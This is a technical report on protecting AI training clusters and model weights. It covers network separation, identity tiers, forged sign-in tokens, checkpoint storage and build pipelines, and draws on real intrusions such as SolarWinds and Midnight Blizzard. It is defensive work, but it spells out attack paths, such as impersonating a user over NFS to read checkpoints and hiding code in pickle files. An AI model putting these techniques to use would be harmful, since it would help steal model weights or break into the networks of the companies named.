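The NSA says that physical separation can be expensive because it needs more network devices, cabling and servers. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* also lists console servers, which give direct access to a device's serial port, as well as jump servers, firewalls and VPN gateways. The extra cost is smaller for a SuperPOD, because its out-of-band network already includes the 69 small switches that the BMCs plug into. As a rough estimate, giving each of these switches two uplinks to new central switches would take 138 cables, about four 64-port switches and a pair of firewalls. This equipment would cost very little compared with 4,608 GPUs. Staff time would probably cost more than the equipment, since a second network would soon become a weakness if nobody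 updated it.

Reliability is the other reason to separate the hardware. Administrators most need the out-of-band network when the main one has failed. If the two networks share central switches, a faulty update to those switches could disable both, leaving administrators no remote way to restart servers or correct the switches.

A separate management network doesn't guarantee access during an outage. In October 2021, Facebook's engineers ran a command during maintenance that disconnected the company's data centers and took its services down for about six hours. Facebook said afterwards that its normal and out-of-band access had both failed. The outage also broke DNS, which many internal repair tools relied on. The company had to send engineers to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down.

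An emergency path should work without the main network's routers, name service and sign-in system. This conflicts with zero trust, which would put a gateway and an identity check in front of every BMC. One compromise is a small separate sign-in system for a few administrators, with physical keys and a list of numeric addresses, reached through a console server on its own line. That line is another way in for attackers. Moore found 6,345 serial console servers on the public internet, and operators probably installed many of them for emergency access.

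### What would settle the choice

The published tests and attacks don't settle whether management networks need physical separation. Researchers have shown repeatedly that an attacker who can contact a BMC can often take it over, but none of the work described here broke through a correctly configured virtual network to reach one. The practical case for new hardware therefore depends on how likely the operator's switches are to fail or be taken over by an attacker.

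An operator can run several useful checks in one maintenance window. With root access on a spare GPU server, staff could try to reach that server's BMC and then another server's. If they succeed, they should turn on port isolation before buying cables. They could also list every person and program that can change the central switches. If the list includes an automation server that accepts connections from researchers' machines, the logical boundary is only as strong as that server. Finally, they could switch off the central Ethernet and try to restart one machine remotely.

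A company that passes these tests and mainly fears criminals could reasonably stay with shared switches. A company that expects state attackers should buy separate switches, because such attackers may know of unreported flaws in the shared ones. The extra hardware costs little compared with the cluster. Both companies need port isolation.

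## Whether corporate and production zones can share identities

Separate switches and firewalls do little against an attacker who can sign in as an administrator. In the zoned version of the example facility, conduit I lets administrators' laptops connect to the administrators' gateway, which has to check who is connecting. If the gateway relies on the accounts staff use for email, anyone who controls those accounts can enter the cluster from the office.

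### One directory, one zone

A *directory* is a database of an organization's users, groups and computers, with their permissions and usually hashes of their passwords. Offices usually use Microsoft's Active Directory. The identity provider, which checks sign-ins, can also confirm users' identities to other services. With *single sign-on*, a user signs in once and many services accept the result. *Federation* extends this across organizations or directories, so services on one side accept sign-ins checked by the other's identity provider.

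Suppose the corporate network and the cluster have separate cables, switches and firewalls but share one directory, and the gateway between them admits members of a group called "cluster administrators". An attacker who controls the directory can add an account to that group, or reset a real administrator's password, and then connect like any other administrator. The firewall allows the connection, as it was configured to, so the two networks are a single zone for this attacker.

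A second factor helps only if the attacker can't replace it. Someone with enough rights over the identity provider can often remove an employee's security key and register another, so the cluster's second factors need to be registered in a system that corporate administrators can't change.

### Tiers of administrators

Microsoft's *tier model* was designed to stop an attacker from using one compromised office computer to take over the whole directory. Tier 0, the most powerful, contains the directory and everything that can control it. Tier 1 contains servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains laptops and other user devices. Tier 0 credentials must never appear on a Tier 1 or Tier 2 machine, nor Tier 1 credentials on a Tier 2 machine.

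The danger is easiest to see when an administrator signs in to a researcher's infected laptop to fix a problem. Without tiers, the administrator has one account for everything, including the directory:

1. Windows keeps reusable sign-in material in memory so that the administrator doesn't have to retype the password.
2. Malware with full control of the laptop copies this material or acts through the open session. Newer versions of Windows protect some of the material, but not the session itself.
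3. The attacker uses the administrator's rights to request the password hashes of every account in the directory.
4. The attacker signs in as a cluster administrator and connects to the gateway.

With tiers, the administrator signs in with a separate Tier 2 account. The malware can steal that account too, but the account has no rights over servers or the directory. The attacker may still be able to use it to take over other laptops, so the computers that administrators use for Tier 0 work must not accept the Tier 2 account.

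TechyGeeksHome's *Active Directory Tiered Administration Model* describes how to enforce the rule with Windows settings that refuse a Tier 0 sign-in on lower-tier machines. As a result, some administrators need three accounts, and an overly broad setting can lock them out of systems they need. The settings also can't stop an administrator from typing a Tier 0 password into an infected laptop, where a keylogger would capture it even though the laptop refuses the sign-in.

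Tiers give less protection to researchers' accounts, because researchers often have no administrator rights but can read checkpoints with their ordinary accounts. An AI company should therefore assign people to tiers according to what they could steal or damage, which would put someone who can read every checkpoint in the same tier as the server administrators.

### The separate forest and its retirement

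A *forest* is the largest unit of Active Directory and may contain several domains that trust each other. For about a decade, Microsoft recommended a stricter design, called the red forest or ESAE, which puts administrators' accounts in their own forest. The production forest accepts sign-ins from the administrative forest. According to Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests*, selective authentication can restrict those sign-ins to named machines, and ordinary users' accounts do not have to move.

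By March 2021, when Bresman wrote about the change in *Microsoft's Red Forest Is End of Life, What Now?*, Microsoft no longer generally recommended this. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* cites the cost and complexity of a second forest and notes that it protects only the administrators of on-premises directories. The security company Netwrix (2023) adds that the separation doesn't carry over to Microsoft's cloud directory.

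Microsoft still considers the design valid for some isolated sites without cloud services, and it runs a similar one itself because of the "extreme security requirements" of its cloud business. An AI company that expects state attackers is arguably more like Microsoft than like Microsoft's average customer. Microsoft's decision to retire the design is therefore weak evidence against a separate directory for the most valuable weights, though it is a good reason to take the cost seriously.

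The replacement, the *enterprise access model*, covers cloud services, software accounts and AI agents as well as people. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides systems into three planes:

- The control plane decides who gets access. Microsoft means identity systems here, rather than schedulers such as Slurm.
- The management plane contains the tools that configure and operate other systems. A cluster's installation server would belong here.
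- The data and workload plane contains what the business values, including AI models.

An attacker who takes over either of the first two can often control the third indirectly. The rule from the tier model still applies in a broader form. A company must stop anyone with access to a lower plane from using that access to control a higher one.

### Forged sign-in tokens

Federation adds the risk that an attacker could forge a sign-in without anyone's password. In SAML, a widely used federation standard, a service typically sends the user's browser to the identity provider, which checks the password and second factor. The provider then writes a short statement of who the user is, signs it with a private key and returns it through the browser. The service checks the signature against a certificate it already trusts and lets the user in.

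The service doesn't receive the password or the second factor, so an attacker with the private signing key can write a statement naming any user, and the service will accept it. The identity provider isn't involved in the sign-in and has no record of it. Resetting the user's password doesn't help, because the attacker can keep signing statements until the company replaces the key.

The SolarWinds attackers, who first entered many networks through a malicious software update, used this method against some victims. They stole signing keys from the victims' federation servers and forged SAML tokens to reach cloud email. Controlling the office network thus let them control cloud accounts, even though the cloud service's own defenses had not failed.

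An AI cluster that accepts SAML sign-ins from the corporate identity provider has the same exposure. The operator can keep the signing key in a hardware module that doesn't release it, but an attacker who controls the server may still be able to use the module to sign forgeries. Comparing the cluster's list of sign-ins with the identity provider's can reveal forgeries, since a forged sign-in appears only in the cluster's list.

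### From a test tenant to corporate mail

Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds attack, later broke into Microsoft. It started in a *tenant*, a customer's own instance of a cloud directory, with its own users and rules. Microsoft had used this tenant for testing and kept it separate from its corporate tenant.

Microsoft describes the attack in these steps:

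1. The group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. It tried a few common passwords on a limited number of accounts, through home internet connections, to avoid triggering a lockout.
2. It used this access to take over an old test application that had elevated permissions in the corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets software act on data without a user's password.
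3. It created more OAuth applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes, then read corporate email.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and disclosed it a week later. The mailboxes included those of senior leaders, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). Microsoft did not say exactly which permissions the test application had. Wiz, a cloud security company, infers in *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* that the test application could modify other applications, but its reconstruction rests partly on assumptions.

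Microsoft says its current policies would require a second factor on such a tenant. That would have made the first step harder, but the application would still have connected the two tenants. Someone presumably had a reason to give it those permissions, and nobody removed them later. An AI company that puts its cluster in a separate tenant should therefore list every application with permissions in both and treat each one as a conduit. It also has to consider attacks in both directions. Designers usually worry about attackers moving from the office into production, but this group moved into the office from a neglected test environment.

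### Through the synchronization servers

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a criminal group crossed from a large company's own directories into its cloud. The company's subsidiaries had separate Active Directory domains and several cloud tenants in Microsoft's Entra ID. The domains trusted each other, and synchronization servers copied accounts from them into the cloud so that employees could use the same password in both places.

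Microsoft describes an attack in which the attackers already had full control of one domain. They took over a synchronization server and tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but multi-factor authentication and other access rules blocked them. They then moved through trusted domains to a synchronization server for a different tenant.

In that tenant, the attackers found an account used by software. The account had the highest cloud role, Global Administrator, and no registered second factor. They reset its password in the on-premises directory, and the synchronization server copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered their own.

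The cloud administration site accepted this account only from computers joined to both the on-premises and cloud directories, so the attackers tried several company machines until they found a server that met the condition. They then gave themselves control of all the company's Azure storage, copied the data out and deleted much of the original. To keep their access, they also registered their own identity provider as trusted, which let them forge SAML tokens for almost any user without stealing a key.

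Domain trusts and synchronization connected the company's tenants and domains, so the weakest account in any of them was enough to get past the apparent boundaries between them. The strict policies worked in the first tenant. In the second, the device rule only delayed the attackers, because it accepted any of a broad class of company machines, including one they could reach.

Microsoft advises companies to create Global Administrator accounts only in the cloud, with no link to an on-premises directory, and to register a second factor for every privileged user in advance. It has also restricted what synchronization accounts can do. Dark Reading's *Sloppy Entra ID Credentials Attract Hybrid Cloud Ransomware* explains that in a 2024 campaign by the same group, a stolen synchronization account could change the cloud password of any synchronized user.

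### Workstations for administrators

These attackers would have found it much harder to satisfy a rule that accepts only a few dedicated machines. One such machine is a *privileged access workstation*, or PAW, a computer that administrators use only for administration. Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* describes a PAW as protected from the internet and able to run only the necessary administrative programs. It has no email or general web browsing, so phishing is unlikely to reach it.

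The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced principles for these machines in March 2025, in *Privileged access workstations* (2025). The guidance covers industrial and telecoms networks as well as offices, according to the ONE Conference, so it is also relevant to a facility's cooling and power controls.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard* (2026) turns NCSC's approach to administration into detailed requirements. It follows NCSC in using four tiers, from 0 to 3, instead of Microsoft's three. It requires PAWs by default for the top two tiers, and requires *browse-down*, which means administering a system from a device that is more trusted than the system itself. Administering a sensitive server from an ordinary laptop through a gateway is the opposite. The gateway can check the administrator's identity and record the session, but malware on the laptop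 can still send keystrokes to the server.

By that principle, Conduit I in the example facility's table is a mistake. It starts on the corporate network, at a laptop that the administrator also uses for email. It should start at a PAW in its own zone, and the gateway should reject connections from every other machine. Administrators could keep a second laptop for office work, or use the PAW to view a virtual desktop that runs email on another machine. The virtual desktop is more convenient, but a flaw in the viewing program could give an attacker a way into the PAW.

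The department's standard also counts anyone who can modify model weights or training data as a privileged user. That makes sense for a benefits agency, which mainly worries about tampering. An AI company should also include anyone who can read valuable weights, since read access is enough to steal them.

### Four arrangements for an AI facility

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
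|---|---|---|---|
| One identity provider with strict policy | Most uses of stolen passwords and unmanaged devices | Least, with one set of accounts and devices | Control of the provider opens both zones; malware can use a researcher's laptop |
| Separate administrator accounts in the same directory | An infected laptop giving away administrator rights | Two or three accounts per administrator, and PAWs | Control of the directory; researchers' own access to checkpoints |
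| Separate tenant without synchronized accounts | A corporate directory administrator granting themselves access to the cluster | A second set of accounts, policies and logs | Applications or guests with rights in both; shared laptops; failures at the common vendor |
| Separate provider with its own devices | The same, plus infected office laptops and failures at the corporate provider | A second device per user, and staff to run and support the system | Insiders, permitted data transfers and connections that staff add later |

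An identity provider shared by the corporate and production zones can enforce the same rules in both, including time limits on privileged access. The UK Cabinet Office, for example, wants privileged sessions to last no more than 12 hours. A small company that would struggle to run two directories is probably safer with one that it can run well.

A separate tenant from the same vendor is still exposed to that vendor's security failures. The stolen Microsoft signing key that Storm-0558 used in 2023 worked against many customers, so a second Microsoft tenant might also have been exposed. Using a different provider removes this risk only if the cluster rejects sign-ins from the first one.

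With one identity provider, disabling a single account can end a leaver's access to everything, apart from open sessions and copied keys. With two, someone can forget to disable the second account. The Department for Work and Pensions requires immediate removal of privileges when someone leaves, a review every 90 days, and suspension of accounts unused for four weeks. The four-week rule will suspend most forgotten accounts, but not one that an attacker is using.

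An automatic link from the personnel system would solve this, but if the link could create cluster accounts, it would open a new path between the two zones. A link that could only disable accounts would be safer. An attacker who controlled the personnel system could then disrupt work by locking researchers out, but could not give anyone access. The cluster's own staff would have to approve new researchers, and could hand them security keys in person to avoid the unprotected first registration that Storm-0501 exploited.

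Attackers can call the help desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone. If the corporate help desk can reset cluster accounts, using separate identity providers for the corporate and production zones offers little protection against this. The Department for Work and Pensions reports a notable rise in attempts to deceive support staff, and forbids lower-tier accounts from resetting higher-tier ones. Because AI can imitate voices and faces, it also requires staff who receive an administrative request by phone or video to confirm it through a second, cryptographically verifiable channel. An AI company could require people with access to valuable weights to appear in person for a reset, though someone who is traveling might lose several days of work.

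**Recovery.** If attackers destroy a shared directory, the company may lose its office accounts and cluster access at the same time. A separate identity provider would let training continue while staff rebuild the corporate side. Every arrangement needs emergency accounts that work when the normal sign-in system doesn't. NCSC's *Protecting how you administer cloud services* treats emergency access separately from everyday high-risk access. The company should keep the credentials for these accounts offline and set an alarm for any use. It should also keep immutable backups of each directory, since Storm-0501 deleted every backup it could.

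A company could reasonably use the fourth arrangement for cluster administrators and the few people who can read the most valuable checkpoints, and let other researchers use their corporate accounts on a development cluster. Second laptops for 50 people at $2,000 each would cost $100,000, probably less than the yearly salary of one engineer to run the system. Companies that mainly fear criminals could reasonably stop at separate administrator accounts and PAWs.

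Whichever option they choose, operators should first remove the connections between their existing directories. Midnight Blizzard used an old application to cross between tenants that looked separate, and Storm-0501 did so through domain trusts and synchronization servers. A second identity provider that copies its accounts from the first would repeat the problem at greater expense.

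## Checkpoint storage as a path between zones

Separate sign-in systems can keep a stolen corporate account out of the cluster, but they don't stop files from moving between zones. GPU nodes write checkpoints, researchers open them, evaluation and serving systems copy them, and backup software sends them to another site. The operator can't just block these connections to the storage, because each has a legitimate purpose.

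Zoning is harder because checkpoints have to be saved quickly. If a full SuperPOD's storage traffic passed through a firewall that inspects 100 Gb/s, saving a 2 TB checkpoint would hold up training for 160 seconds instead of about six. Operators are therefore likely to leave the path between GPU nodes and storage open and rely on the file system to control access.

### One checkpoint's route

The example facility needs three more parts to follow a checkpoint all the way to a product: an evaluation cluster that tests models, a serving system that answers users' requests, and an *object store*, which programs read and write over HTTPS with an access key instead of mounting it. The checkpoint moves from GPU memory first to a *parallel file system*, which spreads files over many storage servers.

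| Step | Boundary crossed | What controls access | Copies left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory to the node's own drive | None | The node's operating system | On the drive, until someone erases it |
| Node to parallel file system | Computing to storage | User numbers or addresses that the node sends | Earlier checkpoints from the same run |
| Parallel file system to object store | Fast storage to long-term storage | The copying program's account and key | Often kept for years |
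| Object store to evaluation cluster | Storage to evaluation | The evaluation cluster's key | On the evaluation nodes |
| Object store to serving system | Storage to a zone that handles outside requests | The serving system's key | On every server that runs the model |
| Either store to backup | Often out of the facility | The backup software's account | Snapshots and off-site copies |

Some jobs skip the first step, which shortens the pause in training. The third step is often unavoidable. Guo and colleagues explain that parallel file systems slow down as they fill, so some supercomputing centers delete old files, and users have to move their results elsewhere.

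A thief needs only one of these copies. The copies on the serving system are closest to the internet. They usually contain only the weights, so they are faster to steal than full checkpoints, which also include optimizer state.

### How file systems decide whom to trust

NFS is a common protocol for sharing files over a network. Its basic sign-in method, AUTH_SYS, attaches a user number and group numbers to each request, and the server accepts them without proof. Debian's *exports.man*, the manual for the Linux NFS server, lists this method as the default and notes that it has "no cryptographic security".

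In the example facility, suppose a valuable checkpoint belongs to user 2002, and an attacker has gained root on a GPU node through a job submitted by user 1001. If the attacker requests the file as root, *root squashing* blocks the request by treating it as if it came from an anonymous user with few rights. Linux enables this setting by default. However, root can become any other user on its own machine with a single command, as Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns. The attacker switches to user 2002 and repeats the request, and the server sends the checkpoint. Root squashing protects files that only root may read, but checkpoints are rarely restricted that way.

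Some designs lack even this protection. Arnette's *NetApp AFF A90 Storage Systems with NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD* gives the settings for connecting NetApp storage to a SuperPOD. The rule for training data accepts AUTH_SYS requests from a range of 65,536 addresses and lets root keep its privileges. Root on any GPU node in that range could read every checkpoint without impersonating another user.

With Kerberos, users prove their identity with a ticket instead of a user number. They get the ticket by signing in to a central server, and the file server can verify it. Someone with root on a GPU node can still use the tickets of people whose jobs are running there, but can't impersonate anyone else in the company. NFS can also use Kerberos to encrypt traffic or detect changes to it. If the central server is the corporate directory, though, an attacker who controls that directory can still obtain tickets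 for the cluster.

Myklebust and Lever explain in *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* why AUTH_SYS remains common anyway. Administrators using Kerberos have to supply keys to every client machine, including temporary ones, and Kerberos encryption is hard to speed up with special hardware. Tickets also expire, so a two-month training run needs a way to renew them.

Myklebust and Lever's standard encrypts NFS traffic with TLS, the protocol that secures websites, and can require each client machine to prove its identity. This would keep out an unknown machine plugged into the storage network. It doesn't identify users, so root on an approved GPU node could still pose as user 2002. The standard also covers only the ordinary internet transports, TCP and UDP, so it doesn't apply to Arnette's settings, which use RDMA, a faster method that moves data directly between machines' memory.

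### Limiting clients in Lustre

Lustre, a parallel file system that many supercomputers use, can limit what someone can do with a forged user number. Its *nodemap* feature sorts client machines into groups by network address. An administrator can restrict each group to mounting its own subdirectory and give it its own range of user numbers.

In an example from The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), each group, or tenant, gets a range of 100,000 user IDs. User 5 in the first group becomes user 100,005 in storage, while user 5 in the second becomes user 200,005. Root in the first group can impersonate any user in that group but cannot specify the ID of a user in the second. Lustre blocks machines that belong to no group. An AI company could give each sensitive project its own group.

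The protection depends on clients' addresses being genuine. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, says the operator can either deny users root on client machines or require a cryptographic key. If a key is required, the server looks up the group from the client's address and checks the request against that group's key, so a false address alone isn't enough. Buisson also described a newer method that identifies groups by key and ignores addresses, so administrators wouldn't have to edit address lists when a node changes projects. That method was unfinished in 2025, and The Lustre Collective still listed weak tenant authentication as a gap in 2026.

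Groups also work less well when several projects share a machine. In current versions, each client can belong to only one group, so container software has to keep the projects apart. A job that escapes its container might reach another project's directory.

Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* says that root squashing in its managed Lustre service is "best effort" and off by default, and that a client can evade it by using another machine's address. Google tells customers to rely mainly on firewall rules, whereas the SuperPOD's shared storage relies on file permissions. With either design, an operator could easily assume that the other layer is controlling access.

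### How storage joins zones by accident

Sharing a home directory between zones is probably the easiest mistake to make. A home directory contains startup files that run whenever its owner signs in. If an office computer and a login server both mount the directory, malware on the office computer can add a command to one of those files, and the login server will run it the next time the researcher signs in. A firewall between the two machines does not prevent this, because each connects only to the file server. Guo and colleagues note that data-transfer servers may also share cluster storage over protocols that let ordinary computers mount it, which could create the same path.

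Storage servers can sit on several networks. In Arnette's design, the same controllers provide training data over the storage fabric and home directories over the in-band network, and their management ports are on the out-of-band network. Software divides the controllers into *storage virtual machines* with separate addresses and volumes. Sharing the controllers saves buying a second system and is reasonable for ordinary research data. But an administrator, or an attacker with that administrator's account, could expose the training data to the in-band network with a few commands, so the most valuable checkpoints justify separate hardware.

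A serving system may need only one model from an object store, but if its key gives access to every checkpoint, anyone who breaks into the system can also download the unreleased ones. The operator should give each system a read-only key limited to the models it uses, preferably one that expires within hours, and can use bucket policies to restrict where keys work.

Snapshots and backups are easy to forget because nobody uses them day to day. A *snapshot* preserves a file system at one moment, usually including its permissions. If a researcher restricts access to a checkpoint on Tuesday, it may still be readable in Monday's snapshot, and deleting the checkpoint doesn't remove it from the snapshot either. Backup software needs to read almost everything, so its account is a valuable target for attackers. The attacker who breached LastPass took customers' vaults from backups.

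Guo and colleagues say supercomputing centers often don't back up users' data by default and expect users to keep their own copies. At an AI company, having no official backups would encourage researchers to put weights in places the operator doesn't know about.

### Checkpoints that carry code

A checkpoint can also carry an attack into another zone through what looks to a firewall like a normal file transfer. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, has traditionally saved checkpoints with *pickle*, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. These instructions can import and run a function, so an attacker who can write to a shared checkpoint folder could hide a command in a file that runs when a machine in a more sensitive zone loads it.

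PyTorch's weights_only option limits loading to the kinds of data a checkpoint normally needs, and it has been on by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. The announcement, *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*, called the old default inherently unsafe and cited a ByteDance intern's attack on large clusters. The new default broke some existing code, and a researcher in a hurry can still turn the option off.

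Three months later, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with the option on. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, so people who had moved to 2.6 were safe from it. The people most misled were those who had stayed on an older version and turned the option on themselves. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation treated the option as safe.

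A second flaw did affect versions with the new default. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that, in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in the restricted loader and potentially run code. The record listed no known attacks as of January 30, 2026. Fixes can take a long time to reach users. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in one Debian release as vulnerable.

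Safer formats leave out the instructions. A *safetensors* file begins with a list of each array's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. A program reads these into memory without executing any code from the file. PyTorch 2.8 added support for the format to its system for saving checkpoints from many machines.

The program that reads a safetensors file could still have a bug, and an attacker could still change the weights to make the model misbehave. Models also often come with separate code files, which need the same review as any other software.

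### Separate stores and one-way promotion

A safer design separates files by what they contain and gives each store different rules:

| Store | Contents | Who writes | Who reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full checkpoints | One project's GPU nodes | The same nodes and the promotion server |
| Release | Signed weights in a safe format | The promotion server | Evaluation and serving systems, each limited to its own models |
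| Code | Signed packages | The build system | All nodes |
| Logs | Measurements and error messages | All nodes, up to a size limit | Researchers and monitoring staff |

Researchers can then read logs without mounting the storage that holds the weights. Without the size limit, a malicious job could write the weights to the log store.

*Promotion* is the controlled copying of a checkpoint from the training store to the release store:

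1. A researcher requests a particular checkpoint and says where it should go.
2. The promotion server opens the training store read-only. Lustre can enforce this for a group of machines, according to Buisson (2024), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*.
3. A disposable container with no network connection loads the file, removes the optimizer state and saves the weights as safetensors. Any hidden code runs in the container, where it can reach only that checkpoint.
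4. A separate program checks the new file's format, signs it and copies it to the release store.
5. Evaluation and serving systems verify the signature before loading the file. They can't write to the release store or connect to the training store.

An attacker who takes over the serving system can still steal the model it runs, but can't use the stores to send a malicious file back to the training nodes. Open models from the internet need a similar conversion before they enter the training store. The promotion server can read every project's checkpoints, so researchers shouldn't be able to log in to it. Its signing key should be kept in a hardware security module.

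The operator should also keep encryption keys outside the storage zone. Before writing its part of a checkpoint, each GPU node would encrypt it with a key from a service in another zone. Storage servers, snapshots and backups would then hold only encrypted data. An attacker who posed as user 2002 would get a file they couldn't read, provided the key service checked the job's identity by some means other than the user number. NVIDIA's write guideline of 320 GB/s is about 0.56 GB/s for each of the 576 servers in a full SuperPOD, and one modern processor core can encrypt data at that rate.

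An attacker with root on a node that loads a checkpoint can still take the key from memory, as CircleCI's attacker did. Training also comes to depend on the key service, because jobs can't restart if it fails. If the company loses the keys, it loses the checkpoints, so it needs an offline copy of the keys, protected at least as well as the weights.

### What it costs researchers

Waiting for approval to move a checkpoint between zones could take hours, much longer than copying it. At 5 GB/s, 500 GB of weights takes 100 seconds to copy, and conversion might add a few minutes. If a person had to review every checkpoint, a run that saves one every hour would need 24 approvals a day. Promoting checkpoints to the evaluation cluster automatically, and requiring human approval only for serving, would avoid most of the delay.

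Researchers would feel the other restrictions more often. They would lose notebook access to checkpoints and have to keep separate settings files for the office and the cluster. Some older scripts would stop working because they store custom Python objects in checkpoints. Anyone investigating a failed run would have to do it as a job in the training zone, because the optimizer state they need never leaves the training store.

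A small company could start with changes that researchers would barely notice: separate home directories, a different object-store key for each system, and snapshots that ordinary users can't open. Moving to safetensors takes more work, but each project only has to do it once. The promotion server and key service need staff to run them, so they make the most sense for models whose theft would seriously hurt the company.

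## Monitoring, build and deployment tools that cross zones

The promotion server connects to only two stores, but most facilities also run tools that connect to nearly everything. In the zoned version of the example facility, the monitoring server uses four of the eleven conduits. It opens connections to the GPU nodes, the BMCs and the facility controls, and accepts requests from the notebook server. An attacker who breaks into it from the notebook server is then one permitted connection away from three more zones.

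Zone boundaries still hinder an attacker who controls an ordinary machine, but they do much less against one who controls a tool that has a key or an *agent* (a small program that runs the tool's commands) in every zone. The damage that attacker can do depends on whether the tool can only read from each zone or can also give commands there.

### How each tool becomes a bridge

A monitoring server runs unattended, so it has to store credentials for the machines it monitors. An attacker who controls the server can use all of those credentials. Many monitoring products can also restart programs or change settings, and busy administrators tend to grant broad rights once instead of working out the minimum for each machine.

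A build runner downloads a project's source code, installs the outside packages it needs and runs its build scripts. An attacker can hide commands in any of these. Code review doesn't protect a runner that tests changes before anyone reviews them. Many runners also hold keys for publishing what they build. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), a program planted through the hijacked accounts stole secrets from build systems and ran in at least 1,806 repositories.

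A *configuration manager* keeps thousands of servers identical. Its agent typically runs as root on each server and applies instructions from a central server, such as adding an account or replacing a program. Anyone who can edit those instructions has root on every server without breaking into any of them, and the traffic looks like routine maintenance. The SuperPOD's Base Command Manager is a configuration manager.

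Package caches store copies of outside software so that machines without internet access can install it. A cache has to accept requests from the isolated network and fetch files from the internet, so it necessarily connects the two. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that in July 2026, a permitted package proxy became a way out of an isolated test environment at OpenAI.

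### SolarWinds Orion

Orion, a product of the US company SolarWinds, monitors and configures servers and network equipment. Customers commonly gave it "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor all their systems, according to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020). The Russian group Midnight Blizzard compromised Orion and later broke into Microsoft.

The attackers put a program into SolarWinds' automated build system that inserted a backdoor into Orion during the build, leaving its source code unchanged. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they had been inside the company for at least nine months when they first tested this method in October 2019. SolarWinds released the backdoored versions to customers between March and June 2020, signed with its real certificate, so checking the signature would not have revealed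 the problem.

Once installed, the backdoor contacted a server on the internet, and the attackers chose which victims to pursue. They used their privileged access to attack those victims' identity systems, sometimes forging sign-in tokens, and read email and other data. The campaign became public in December 2020, about nine months after the first release containing the backdoor.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of Orion, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. The US government identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies as targets, according to SecurityWeek. The counts can differ because the same attackers also entered some networks without using Orion, according to CISA.

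Most of the 18,000 escaped because the attackers weren't interested in them, but some were better protected. SolarWinds says the backdoor could not have affected customers who ran Orion on a server without internet access. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections would have neutralized the malware. It had seen victims whose firewalls did this, and the attackers got no further into their networks. The restriction would have caused little disruption, since SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion had no need to contact unknown servers.

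CISA added that blocking outbound traffic doesn't work against every kind of intrusion and may be impractical for some agencies. Security experts told SC Magazine that this measure alone would not have kept the attackers out. That is fair, because the group also guessed passwords and misused badly protected administrator accounts. But the evidence on how the measure affected the Orion backdoor is unusually direct, because some networks had both the malware and the firewall rule.

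In its instructions for cleaning up after the attack, CISA counted every machine that shared a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion as part of the same network. By that definition, the example facility's computing, hardware-control and facility zones are one network if the monitoring server uses the same password in all three.

### Management consoles and build pipelines

An attacker may need only a management tool's ordinary functions to do serious harm. In March 2026, attackers used the Microsoft environment of Stryker, a medical technology company, to wipe tens of thousands of employee devices without malware, according to Paganini's *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (2026). Stryker's medical devices were unaffected, but its electronic ordering systems went offline.

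Outside researchers suspect that Stryker's attackers misused Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing company devices, which can erase a lost laptop remotely. VPN Central's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations* reports that Stryker has not confirmed this or the attackers' claim of more than 200,000 devices. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, AI companies face a similar risk if the tool that manages office laptops also manages administrators' dedicated workstations. An attacker who controls that tool can install software on the workstations and reach the cluster.

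Attackers found a way into AI companies through build pipelines in 2026. On March 31, a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) acknowledges that the workflow had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI thinks the malware probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of the order of the job's steps, but replaced it anyway. The company blamed a setting that identified one component by a movable label instead of an exact version, and the lack of a waiting period for newly published packages.

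In May, malware in another library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' devices that hadn't yet received the waiting period, which the company was still introducing. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware copied a limited number of credentials from code repositories, and that some of those repositories held signing certificates. The company found no sign that the attack reached its production systems. TanStack's own build system had published the malicious packages. Its maintainers blamed "a cache that everyone in the chain implicitly trusted", according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026).

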